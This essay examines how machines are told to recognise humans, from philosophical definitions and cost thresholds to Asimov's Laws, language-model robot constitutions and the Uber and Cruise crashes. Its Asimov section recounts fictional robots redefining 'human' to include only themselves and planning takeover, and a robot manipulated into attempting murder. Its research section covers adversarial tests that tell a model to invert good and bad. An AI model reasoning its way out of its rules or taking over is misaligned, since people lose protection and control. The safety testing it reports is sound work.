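# Who counts as a human for an AI system: how machines are told to recognise people, and how they get it wrong

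## What it takes to give a machine the category "human"

Many machines have to treat humans differently from everything else. A self-driving car must brake for a person in the road but may drive over a plastic bag. A website that offers free accounts has to admit people and keep out bots, programs that can open accounts by the thousand. The robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction must obey orders from humans. A counter above a station entrance should count the passengers and ignore their suitcases. Some proposals for very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would give it the long-term goal of serving humanity, which requires some answer to who counts as human.

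The designers of any such system have to supply a criterion for deciding that something is a human. The criterion can be based on appearance, behaviour, biological origin or legal status. Sensors rarely measure any of these properties directly, so the system relies on a proxy, a measurable sign that stands in for the property, such as an upright walking shape in a camera image. Most errors occur because some humans lack the sign and some things that are not human show it.

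People seldom have to define "human". They learn to recognise one another long before they could state a rule, and when a body or a voice puzzles them they can look again or ask. The English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, was confident that anyone who saw a creature of his own shape would call it a man, even if it had no more reason all its life than a cat or a parrot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* reports one scholarly reading on which Aristotle did not look for a definition either, but simply accepted the everyday division of the animal world. When he described what distinguishes humans, he gave a long list that included speech, hands, upright posture, blinking and hair on both eyelids.

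An engineer cannot leave it to common sense to settle who counts as human for a machine. Somebody has to write a rule or choose the labelled examples from which a program learns one. If those examples include nobody in a wheelchair, the effect may be much the same as a written rule that humans walk.

### Four families of criteria

Appearance is the oldest of these criteria and the easiest to turn into a test. A speaker in Plato's dialogue the *Statesman* repeatedly divides animals into smaller groups and ends up defining humans as featherless bipeds. According to the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius in *Vitae philosophorum* (Hicks's translation, 1925), Plato's audience applauded the definition, and Diogenes the Cynic, a philosopher known for public mockery, plucked a fowl and carried it into the lecture room with the words "Here is Plato's man". The definition then gained the clause "having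 broad nails". The biographer wrote more than five centuries after the supposed event, so it may never have happened, but the story shows how a definition based on appearance can include things that are not human.

The plucked fowl has two legs and no feathers but is not human. The definition also excludes some humans, such as a man who has lost a leg. The added clause about broad nails rules out the fowl, but it still admits a shop mannequin and excludes the man. It also excludes people who have no hands or feet and therefore no nails. When a test requires every feature on a list, adding a requirement can only shrink the set of things that pass, so a requirement added to exclude nonhumans never readmits a human and may exclude more of them.

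Behaviour looks like a better guide, because it is closer to what people tend to think is special about humans. René Descartes gave this idea its classic form in part five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He imagined machines that looked like humans and copied human actions as closely as possible, and he held that two tests, one of them language, would still expose them. He allowed that a machine might utter words, even words suited to what happened to it, such as a cry of pain when someone touched it in a certain place. But he denied that it could arrange words in varied ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest humans can.

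The other test was flexible action. Descartes wrote that a machine might do some things as well as humans or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it did not act from understanding. He argued that reason is a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. No machine, he thought, could in practice contain enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life. The argument assumes that machinery has to be special-purpose, so it would not apply to a machine that acquired a general ability to respond.

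Alan Turing later based his imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a human by conversation alone, on much the same idea as the language test. Descartes's confidence now looks misplaced. In *Not Quite Like Us?* (2023), the law professor Daniel Gervais observes that machines now equal or beat humans at dozens of cognitive tasks that until recently only humans could perform. He looks for the difference in what a machine is and how it works rather than in what it can do. The tests also exclude some humans. Descartes saw part of this problem, noting that people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood. Many people who cannot speak would therefore pass the language test, but a newborn baby would fail it, as would an adult whom a stroke has left unable to use language in any form.

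A person who cannot walk or talk still belongs to the species *Homo sapiens*, so biological origin seems to avoid these troubles, but it is hard to say what makes something a member of a species. An atom is gold if it has 79 protons, wherever it came from. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued that species have no such defining trait, one that all members share and no other organisms have.

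The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument against defining humans by a shared trait. No trait is necessary, because some humans lack legs, an internal organ, or the capacity for language. Genes do not provide a common feature either. Evolution depends on variation, so even a trait that every living human shared could disappear from some of their descendants, who would be no less human. A shared trait is also unlikely to be sufficient, because related species inherit the same genes and unrelated ones can evolve the same features independently. Language and a sense of oneself as a moral agent separate humans from other life on Earth, but some humans lack both, and extraterrestrial beings might conceivably have them.

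An organism is human chiefly because human parents produced it, which gives it a place in a particular network of descent. Hull allowed one exception, an entity synthesised by scientists that went on to have offspring with ordinary humans. Some philosophers dispute even the requirement of descent, arguing that biologists use several legitimate concepts of species. Others accept Hull's point about essences but resist the further conclusion that human nature does not exist. Machery, in *A Plea for Human Nature*, argues that one important notion of human nature is compatible with evolutionary biology. Ramsey, in *Human Nature*, rejects essences and proposes an account based on clusters of traits.

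Even after these replies, Hull's argument still roughly describes the engineer's position. Humans have typical traits, and a detector can use them very successfully. But the traits are statistical, and a person at the edge of the distribution is as human as one in the middle. Descent does determine who is human, but a car's camera cannot observe it.

Legal status avoids the biology by relying on a decision that institutions have already made. It suits a machine that can consult a register or inspect a passport. But people make that decision, and Gervais recalls how humans have used their power over law to exclude other humans, as with slavery and the denial of the vote to women. The machine also has to infer status from a document, so it may reject a refugee without papers and accept a thief with a stolen passport.

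### Human organism, person and natural person

Some of the confusion about who counts as human comes from using one word for three things. A human organism is a living member of the species Homo sapiens. A person, in the philosophical sense, is a being of any species with the relevant mental capacities or moral standing. A natural person, in law, is an individual human being, as opposed to a company or other body that the law treats as a person.

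Locke separated the first two of these. He defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection". If people heard a parrot discourse and philosophise, he thought, they would call it a very intelligent rational parrot, and they would still call a human without reason a man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity* takes the passage as evidence that Locke was open to persons who are not human. Thomas Aquinas had also counted angels as persons, and Immanuel Kant later preferred to write of "rational beings", of whom humans were only one possible kind. On such a view, being human is not necessary for being a person, nor is it sufficient, because some humans lack the relevant capacities.

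The legal category does not fully match either of the others. Gervais points out that the law can make a "person" of anything it likes, including lakes, rivers and corporations. He considers who counts as a natural person a separate and much harder question. Most people would say a machine does not count because it has no human body or no human brain. Gervais tests this answer by imagining surgeons who replace someone's brain with a machine, put a human brain into a robot, or replace parts of a brain one at a time while keeping its layout. In these cases, the body and brain criteria conflict, or the brain criterion gives no clear answer.

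Ordinary cases can also meet one definition and fail another. A newborn is a human organism and a natural person but lacks the reflection that Locke's definition requires. A company has legal personality but is neither an organism nor a thinking being. If someone built a machine with the mental life of an adult, it might be a person in Locke's sense without being a human organism.

A system's purpose largely determines which of the three it should track. A braking system should protect living human bodies, whether or not they can reason. An electoral register should list natural persons of a certain age and citizenship. The choice is least clear when a system's goal refers to humanity as a whole. Sauchelli notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that writers on the dangers of AI rarely specify what they mean by "humanity" or "us", and who those words include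 depends on contested theories of what we fundamentally are.

### Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

Whatever criterion a system uses, it can make a false rejection, treating a human as not human, or a false acceptance, treating something that is not human as human. Most modern detectors give a score, which designers often interpret as the probability that the thing before the sensor is human. The system treats the thing as human if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false rejections but more false acceptances.

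A standard result in decision theory gives the best place for the threshold once someone has put a cost on each error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle: choose the classification with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities. Let h be the cost of treating a human as non-human, let a be the cost of treating a non-human as human, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that the thing is human, the two options have these expected costs:

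- treating it as non-human costs p × h, because the decision is wrong only if the thing is human;
- treating it as human costs (1 − p) × a, because the decision is wrong only if it is not.

Treating the thing as human has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × a is less than p × h, or equivalently when p is greater than a/(a + h). *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the same formula in the terms used for medical and financial screening.

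Suppose a car detects something ahead, and that braking for an object that turns out to be a bag does 1 unit of harm, while failing to brake for a human does 10,000. The car should then brake if the probability that the object is a person is above 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. At a probability of one in a thousand, driving on has an expected harm of 10 and braking has an expected harm of just under 1. A car with such a low threshold will make a great many unnecessary stops. If unnecessary braking is itself dangerous, say because a lorry is close behind, its harm might be 100 units instead of 1. The threshold then rises to about 0.01, nearly a hundred times higher, although the harm of failing to brake for a person is unchanged.

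The designer of a sign-up form may regard losing a customer and admitting a bot as equally bad. Then a equals h and the threshold is 0.5, which *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) identifies as the optimum whenever the two errors are weighted equally. The form therefore refuses an account to a visitor with a 40% chance of being human. The website's owner sets the values of a and h. The owner loses only one customer, but the person turned away may have needed the service badly, and the formula doesn't require the owner to include that harm in h.

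The rule also works only as well as the detector's probabilities are calibrated. In a calibrated detector, about 30% of the things that score 0.3 are human, and the same holds for other scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that a designer with calibrated scores knows how to move the threshold when the costs or the mix of cases change. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* warns that fixed thresholds lose their guarantees when a classifier's probabilities are overconfident or otherwise poorly calibrated.

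Whether a web form admits a human visitor can depend on how many of its other visitors are bots. Suppose she behaves in a way that is four times as common among humans as among bots. If humans and bots visit in equal numbers, the probability that she is human is 0.8, and the form admits her. If bots outnumber humans nine to one, the same behaviour gives a probability of only about 0.31, and the form refuses her.

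Overconfidence has worse consequences for the car. A threshold of 0.0001 is very low, but it still protects only people whom the detector scores above it. If the training images contained almost nobody on crutches, the detector may give a man on crutches a score of 0.00005, and the car will drive on even though the threshold is where the formula puts it.

Some systems can also pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) analyses this option for medical decisions, assuming that each review has a fixed cost and that reviewers make no mistakes. Under those assumptions, review is best when the probability falls between two thresholds, and an automatic decision is best outside them. If both errors on the sign-up form cost 1 and a review costs 0.1, the form should refuse automatically when the probability that the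 applicant is human is below 0.1, admit automatically when it is above 0.9, and send everyone in between to a member of staff. If a review costs 0.5 or more, it is never better than an automatic decision. A car half a second from a collision has no time for human review, and a free website with millions of visitors may decide that it cannot afford it.

### How an average hides a minority

Developers often summarise a check by a single error rate, which can look excellent even when the check fails one group badly. In an invented example, 10,000 out of a million people have bodies that differ markedly from those the developers used to build the check. It wrongly rejects 20% of this group and 0.5% of everyone else, so its overall error rate is only about 0.7%.

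| Group | People | False rejection rate | People rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical bodies | 990,000 | 0.5% | 4,950 |
| Atypical bodies | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 0.695% | 6,950 |

The overall rejection rate of 0.695% is less than 0.2 percentage points above the majority's rate. But the check is forty times as likely to reject a member of the minority, and the minority, 1% of the population, makes up nearly 29% of the people rejected. Even if the check rejected every member of the minority, the overall rate would be only 1.495%, and its makers could still truthfully report that it accepts more than 98% of people.

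Lowering the average rate does not necessarily help the minority. If engineers cut the majority's rate from 0.5% to 0.3% and leave the minority's unchanged, the overall rate falls by more than a quarter, to 0.497%, but the same 2,000 people remain shut out.

An ordinary trial is also unlikely to reveal the problem. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten members of the minority, and the check would reject about two of them and five people from the majority. A tester who expected five rejections and saw seven would reasonably attribute the difference to chance. To measure the minority's rejection rate, the tester has to recruit members of that group deliberately and report their results separately. If the trial included 500 of them, the check would reject about 100.

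The two groups also differ in what happens after a rejection. If the check rejects majority members because of poor light or a badly held camera, they can try again, and if the failures are independent, only about 25 in a million will fail twice. When the cause is the shape of someone's face or the way they move, the same problem is present on the second attempt.

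## Asimov's robots: rules that use the word "human" without defining it

In the robot stories that Isaac Asimov began publishing in 1940, engineers build a short code of conduct into the brain of almost every robot. The code first appeared in full in "Runaround" (1942). It consists of three laws in order of priority:

- First Law: a robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm.
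- Second Law: a robot must obey orders from human beings, unless obeying would break the First Law.
- Third Law: a robot must keep itself from being destroyed, unless one of the first two Laws requires otherwise.

The phrase "human being" determines whom a robot must protect and obey, but the Laws do not define it. Suppose a robot wrongly concludes that a man is not human. The First Law forbids injuring only humans, so it no longer protects him, and the Second Law no longer requires the robot to obey his order to stop. If he then tries to damage the robot, the Third Law requires it to defend itself against him. If a robot instead mistakes a machine for a human, it must protect the machine and obey any orders the machine gives.

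A correct definition would still not be enough, because the robot also has to know that a human is there. Elijah Baley, the detective in *The Naked Sun* (1957), complains that the First Law covers only the harm a robot knows about. One robot can add a chemical to a glass of milk and another can serve it, and neither knows that it is poisoning someone. Baley also imagines a warship with a robot brain and no crew. It would assume that other ships had no crews either, and could fire on them without knowingly breaking any Law. In "Reason" (1941), the robot in charge of a solar power station refuses to believe that its beams go to planets with people on them, and its human colleagues fear that it will let the beams stray.

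### Definitions that fail in the stories

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), the information-systems specialist Roger Clarke read the stories as thought experiments about a design. He pointed out that whoever chooses a robot's description of a human can manipulate the robot's behaviour. He gave skin colour, height and accent as features the description might use, and Asimov wrote stories about two of these features.

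In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria tell their robots that only those who speak with a Solarian accent are human. The robots can therefore kill a visitor without breaking the First Law. Taken literally, the accent rule would also reject a Solarian who could not speak and accept a foreigner who could imitate the accent. The Solarians chose the rule to exclude outsiders, whereas real detectors mostly fail people their designers overlooked.

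Height also determines who counts as human in *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn* (1958). The people of Sirius have bred themselves to be uniformly tall and similar in appearance. One of them persuades his robot that John Bigman Jones, who is much shorter, is not human, and orders it to kill him, which it very nearly does. A robot that has met only Sirians has little evidence against the claim. The First Law doesn't restrain the Sirian because he both gives the order and supplies the definition of "human" that permits it.

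In "Evidence" (1946), a politician accuses a rival candidate, Stephen Byerley, of being a robot and asks how Byerley's conduct could prove it. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that breaking one of the Laws would prove Byerley is not a robot, but keeping them would not prove that he is one, because a very good man would also avoid hurting others, defer to proper authority and look after himself. Byerley later punches a heckler in public, which seems to prove he is human. Calvin then remarks that a robot could hit the heckler if the heckler were also a robot, so the punch is proof only if the heckler is known to be human.

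"That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) begins with the reasonable worry that the Second Law, read literally, makes a robot obey a child, a criminal or a well-meaning person who does not understand the consequences of an order. Two advanced robots, George Nine and George Ten, agree that a robot should give weight to orders from a human who is fit by mind, character and knowledge. They decide to disregard bodily form because it has nothing to do with this kind of fitness. Each then judges the other fitter than any person around them. They conclude that they are the true humans and that the Laws exist for their benefit, and they go into hibernation until the time comes to take over.

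The robots' mistake is to take a standard for ranking humans and use it to decide who is human. If they have the minds the story gives them, they may well be persons in Locke's sense, which would be a reason to respect them. But that would not make them human beings as the First Law uses the term, and it would be even less reason to think that an ignorant human is no longer human.

Asimov told a gentler version in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Andrew, a household robot, wants to be recognised as a man. He moves from a metal body to one that looks human, then designs artificial organs for himself, which human patients also come to use. He describes his body as "a canvas on which I intend to draw a man", and a roboticist calls this a puny ambition. His opponents concede one feature at a time, until the only difference left is his brain, which does not wear out. Andrew has a surgeon alter it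 so that he will die, and the world's government declares him human. Other animals die too, so mortality can hardly be what makes someone human. Andrew's mortality removes the voters' last objection, and a legal decision then changes his status.

### "All members of the species"

The robots in *Robots and Empire* eventually propose defining humans as "all members of the species, Homo sapiens". They reason that if different makers give their robots different narrow definitions, the result can only be vast destruction.

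This definition deals with most of the earlier cases. It includes the visitor to Solaria whatever her accent and Bigman whatever his height. It excludes both Georges, however fit they are, and Andrew, however human his body looks, because no robot has human parents. It also includes babies and people who have lost the use of language, whom a test of mind or conduct might leave out.

The species definition works less well for altered descendants. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set thousands of years later, the Solarians have engineered themselves into hermaphrodites with extra organs that can power whole estates of robots. Their guardian robots recognise only Solarians as human. A robot from elsewhere that used the species definition would have to decide whether the Solarians still belonged to *Homo sapiens*. If biologists classed them as a new species, they would lose that robot's protection,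 even though they descend from humans. Adding "and their descendants" to the definition would include them, but somebody would still have to decide whether any amount of engineering could stop a descendant from counting as human.

The definition also doesn't tell a robot how to recognise a human. A robot that adopts it still needs a proxy, which may be as poor as the Solarian accent. In the same novel, one robot is so humanlike that it confuses an ordinary robot, which reacts more slowly as a result. This would happen even if both robots had a perfect definition of "human".

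The novel's robots also notice that people who control the definitions control the Laws, and they begin to wonder whether robots could modify the Laws. They arrive at a "Zeroth Law", which ranks above the others and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. A human roboticist objects that nobody can point to humanity the way one can point to an injured man. A telepathic robot replies that it can detect the combined hum of human minds. In *Foundation and Earth*, the robot Daneel, who has lived with the Zeroth Law for millennia, admits that in practice robots could never decide what would injure humanity. Clarke thought this development ended with robots applying "human" and "humanity" to themselves as well as to people, and ultimately only to themselves.

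### Pacemakers, artificial limbs and the status of robots

Clarke also considered cyborgs, humans with built-in devices that carry out some of their functions, such as artificial limbs, heart pacemakers, dialysis machines and artificial lungs. He asked whether the notion of a human gradually blurs into that of a robot as people acquire more of these devices, and whether a computer system that gains an expert's knowledge and can learn more gradually becomes hard to tell from a human. He concluded from "The Bicentennial Man" that there is a tenable argument, which he stopped short of endorsing, that giving humans prostheses leads inevitably to the humanisation of robots.

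A woman with a pacemaker is human, and so is a man with two artificial legs. Anyone who accepts this cannot give an electronic heart or metal legs as the reason the robot Andrew is not human. This weakens the objection that a robot is not human because of what its parts are made of.

However, removing a reason to exclude robots does not give a reason to include them. No single artificial part stops someone from being human, but it does not follow that a thing made entirely of artificial parts is human. A library can lose any one of its books and still be a library, but a building with no books is not one. Unlike Andrew, the patients had human parents, and each is the same living organism after the operation as before. If descent is the criterion, a woman who replaced all her limbs would still be human, while a robot that acquired living tissue for every limb would not become human.

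Andrew has a much better case under a criterion based on mental capacities, but then his prostheses are irrelevant. He would be a person because he thinks, plans and cares about his future, and he would already have been one in his first metal body. The comparison with patients is stronger when surgeons replace the brain itself piece by piece, as in the cases that Gervais put to lawyers, than when they fit pacemakers or artificial limbs.

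For a robot's designer, the more immediate danger is to the patients. A robot that treats exposed metal as a sign of a machine may fail to recognise an amputee with an artificial arm as human. It may also recognise her as human but treat the arm as an object it is free to grip or move. As more people have medical devices and more robots have lifelike skin, material becomes less reliable for identifying either.

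Clarke concluded that the stories, taken together, disprove the idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Fiction is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because Asimov needed the Laws to go wrong to have a plot. The stories do show how a rule can stop protecting people even though its wording hasn't changed. Clarke also praised the Laws as egalitarian because they give no class of humans, not even a robot's owner, a better claim to protection than another, but robots on Solaria extend that equality only to people with a Solarian accent.

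### Laws that make the robot identify itself

Two Bulgarian writers added laws about the robot's own identity. In Lyuben Dilov's novel *Icarus's Way* (1974), a Fourth Law requires a robot to establish its identity as a robot in all cases. Dilov explains that designers had been giving robots ever more human forms, at great expense, and that this had caused misunderstandings. Nikola Kesarovski's story "The Fifth Law of Robotics" adds that a robot must know it is a robot. In the story, investigators of a killing find that the victim died in the embrace of a humanlike robot that had not established for itself that it was a robot.

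The two laws depend on each other, since a robot that believes it is human cannot honestly announce that it is a robot. Together they would help with "Evidence", where the difficulty arises because Byerley does not have to say whether he is a robot. They would also allow a safer default. If every robot reliably announced itself, another robot could treat anything humanlike that made no announcement as human, and nobody would have to prove their humanity by accent, height or conduct. But a single maker who ignored the laws could let a machine pass as a person. The default would also not protect a human whom the robot did not see as humanlike, as happened when the Sirian robot met Bigman.

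A British working group convened by two research councils in 2010 put a similar duty on manufacturers. Under the principles it published in 2011, manufacturers should make it clear that a robot is a machine and should not use deceptive designs to exploit vulnerable users.

### Written rules for real robots

As late as 2009, roboticists could dismiss the Laws because they were written in English, which nobody knew how to turn into a program. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall this objection and note that it no longer holds. Engineers can now put written rules in the instructions to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and have the model check a robot's proposed actions against them. Researchers call such a list of rules a constitution, a term borrowed from work on chatbots.

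Google DeepMind built an early example, described in *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024). Over seven months, a fleet of one-armed mobile robots in four office buildings made about 77,000 attempts at tasks such as picking up a sponge. The researchers adapted Asimov's Laws into a constitution for the robots. They removed the clause about harm through inaction, because the robots could do so little, and ranked self-protection above obedience, because people were likely to ask for things that would damage the robots. A separate safety rule barred the robots from attempting tasks involving "humans, animals or living things".

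None of these rules defines "human". In AutoRT, a vision-language model, which turns pictures into text, first describes what the robot's camera sees and lists some objects. A language model reads the description and the rules and proposes tasks. In a second pass, a language model assigns each task to a method of control or rejects it. These later stages work from text, so if the description leaves out a woman standing behind a counter, the language model can't apply the rule about humans to her. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that motion blur, unfamiliar surroundings and objects that the vision model invents can cause errors in later stages.

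The filter's instructions illustrate the distinction partly through sample tasks with the right answers, in which "pick person" violates the rule against injuring humans and "grab the teddy bear" is acceptable. Elsewhere in the system, the engineers averaged several dozen object names to steer the robots towards promising places to work. "Human" is one of these names, listed between "green soda can" and "jar of white candy".

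Because the ban covers all living things, mistaking a person for an animal is less dangerous. If the vision model described a crouching child as a dog, the robot should still leave her alone. Such a broad rule works for a robot that fetches sponges, because it never needs to touch anyone, but a robot that lifts patients out of bed could not follow it.

Ahn and colleagues measured how well the filter worked in ordinary use. Of 259 tasks that the system proposed in 64 scenes, they judged that 31 should have been rejected, and the filter rejected 17 of them, or 55%. All 14 misses were tasks meant for remote control by a person, and the human operators refused them. The researchers also set up five difficult scenes containing people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. With no rules and no filter, 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. Adding rules to the instructions for proposing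 tasks raised the share to 70%, and adding them to the filter as well raised it to 83%. When the researchers prompted the system for unsafe tasks, a filter with the rules caught 34 of 36 bad proposals, against 4 of 36 for a filter without them. These figures cover heavy loads, scissors and tasks that need two arms as well as danger to people, so they do not measure how often the robots failed to notice a person.

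In the 2025 project, Sermanet and colleagues had a model generate dangerous variations on real scenes, write a rule against each danger and merge the rules into constitutions. They then asked a model whether instructions violated a given constitution and compared its answers with human judgements about which instructions were undesirable. In an adversarial version, they told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but keep to the constitution.

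| Constitution, with Gemini 1.5 Pro | Agreement with people | Agreement in adversarial version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Asimov's Laws do surprisingly well in the ordinary version of the test. In the adversarial version they lose 20 percentage points, while the best generated constitution, which runs to about 300,000 characters, loses only about seven. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that short, general rules leave more for the model to interpret, and so depend more on the model being well disposed. The same would apply to the word "human", which each model has to interpret from its training, although the adversarial test did not tamper with that word. On a small set of questions about injuries, the Three Laws scored 87.6% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 92.0% with GPT-4 Turbo. Both models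 are more than two years old, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current robots.

The test mostly doesn't measure whether a model can recognise people, because the model is often told in the question that a person is present. In one item, a young child is watching a recycling robot, and the model is asked about an instruction to ignore the child and crush the rubbish. The injury questions have no pictures and begin with statements such as "I am a 51 year old man". Good scores on these items show sound judgement about what to do near a person the model has already been told about.

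In a live demonstration, the model relied on a camera. When asked about using a knife on whatever lay on a chopping board, it recognised a hand and gave a 92% score for a violation. It cited a rule against harming living things, so it did not have to establish that the hand was human. In another trial, it applied the same rule to an egg. Sermanet and colleagues decline to call this a mistake, since people disagree about the ethics of eating animal products. A prosthetic hand would be a harder case for such a rule, because it is not alive.

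Sermanet and colleagues also tried to stop attackers from persuading a robot that the people around it are unreal, as the Sirian persuaded his robot about Bigman. They added a reminder that the model is observing the real world "with real people" and is not in a game, a film or a simulation. In a test with seven driving situations, including a collision with a pedestrian, a model without a constitution judged six correctly when it reasoned step by step, and all seven when it also had the reminder. This is only slight evidence that the reminder works.

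Some of AutoRT's safeguards did not depend on software recognising humans. The robots stopped moving when the force on their joints exceeded a limit, whatever they had touched, and each had a physical emergency button. At least one supervisor had to keep every robot in sight unless a barrier closed off the work area.

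## Self-driving cars and factory robots: recognising a body in time to stop

A slow office robot can stop when its arm meets resistance. But a car travelling at 45 mph covers about 20 metres every second, so its software has to detect people while they are still far away and estimate where each of them will be when the car arrives.

### From labelled pictures to a forecast

To build a pedestrian detector, engineers usually start by paying people to annotate thousands of street images. The annotators draw a rectangle around each object of interest and give it a label from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "car". A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, then produces its own rectangles and labels for the same images. A training procedure compares the two sets and changes the numbers slightly to bring the network's next rectangles and labels closer to the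 annotators'. After many rounds, the network can find pedestrians in images outside its training set.

The network learns to detect pedestrians from labelled images, without being given a description of one. It picks up whatever visual patterns went with the label, perhaps a head above shoulders or two legs at an angle. It therefore detects pedestrians by their appearance, and which appearances count depends on which people were in the images and how the annotators labelled them.

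In a self-driving car, the network gives each rectangle a score for every label, and the software ignores scores below a threshold. Its designers chose that threshold by weighing the two kinds of error. Suppose a woman walking beside a bicycle scores 0.45 for "cyclist", 0.40 for "pedestrian" and 0.15 for anything else. If the software keeps only the highest score, it labels her a cyclist and doesn't pass the nearly equal score for "pedestrian" to the next stage. A slight change in her pose could reverse the result in the next image.

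A tracker links the rectangles from one image to the next and works out each object's speed and direction. A motion predictor then forecasts where the object will go. It can use the object's label as well as its movement, because cars tend to follow lanes, bollards stay put and pedestrians may cross. A planner then chooses a route and a speed that avoid the forecast positions. A wrong label can cause a collision even when the car has measured the object's position correctly. If the label leads the predictor to forecast that a cyclist will continue along the next lane, the planner has no reason to brake for her.

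### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo modified by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data and reconstructed what its software did.

The system labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The labels and forecasts then changed as follows.

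| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
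| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with the same label. Whenever her label changed, the system discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other", so it assumed the object would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. If an object kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the system gave it the goal of following its lane.

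Each label thus led the system to predict no collision, although Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds. A predictor that had kept a record of her positions could have detected that movement without classifying her.

The correct label would have helped only if it had lasted. The system did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could forecast a crossing from a person's speed and direction if it had continuously labelled them as a pedestrian. In one passage, NTSB investigators attribute the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk. Their later analysis treats the missing label and the missing goal as separate failures, which fits better with a system that could sometimes forecast crossings away from crosswalks.

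Uber had reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing outside crosswalks, which their training covered. The software still relied on where pedestrians are supposed to cross.

The car then lost more time because its designers feared false alarms. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. If the maximum permitted braking still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The car was travelling at 39 mph when she took the wheel,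 just before it hit Herzberg.

The system limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Simple arithmetic from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked without the delay, starting 1.2 seconds before the impact and staying within both limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the permitted rate of build-up, which would have reduced that speed to about 23 mph if the maximum braking force stayed the same. An earlier forecast would have helped far more than either change.

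Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking system during automated driving to avoid radar interference and conflicting commands to the brakes. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A British test centre replicated the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. A second detector that failed in different situations might well have saved her.

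After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking by one second. In Uber's simulation, the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and the car stopped in time. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the result does not show how much each contributed. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

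### The woman under the robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco correctly recognised a woman as a pedestrian and later lost track of her. It detected her 38 seconds before hitting her and tracked her as she waited at a corner and began to cross against the signal. It more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. She left the lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her, and she stopped in the next lane. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

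Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, analysed the robotaxi's data. Cruise (2024) blacked out many passages of Exponent's technical report and filed it with a California regulator as an appendix to a law firm's investigation. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The safety researcher Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, worked independently, using the published documents, and was more critical.

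The robotaxi's software had compared its own route with the forecast paths of the Nissan and the woman, but it had not checked whether the Nissan might hit her. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her, and it then labelled her a "pedestrian" only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact and ordered braking almost immediately after doing so. Koopman explains that the car braked because something was in the road ahead and the software treated it as a possible vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

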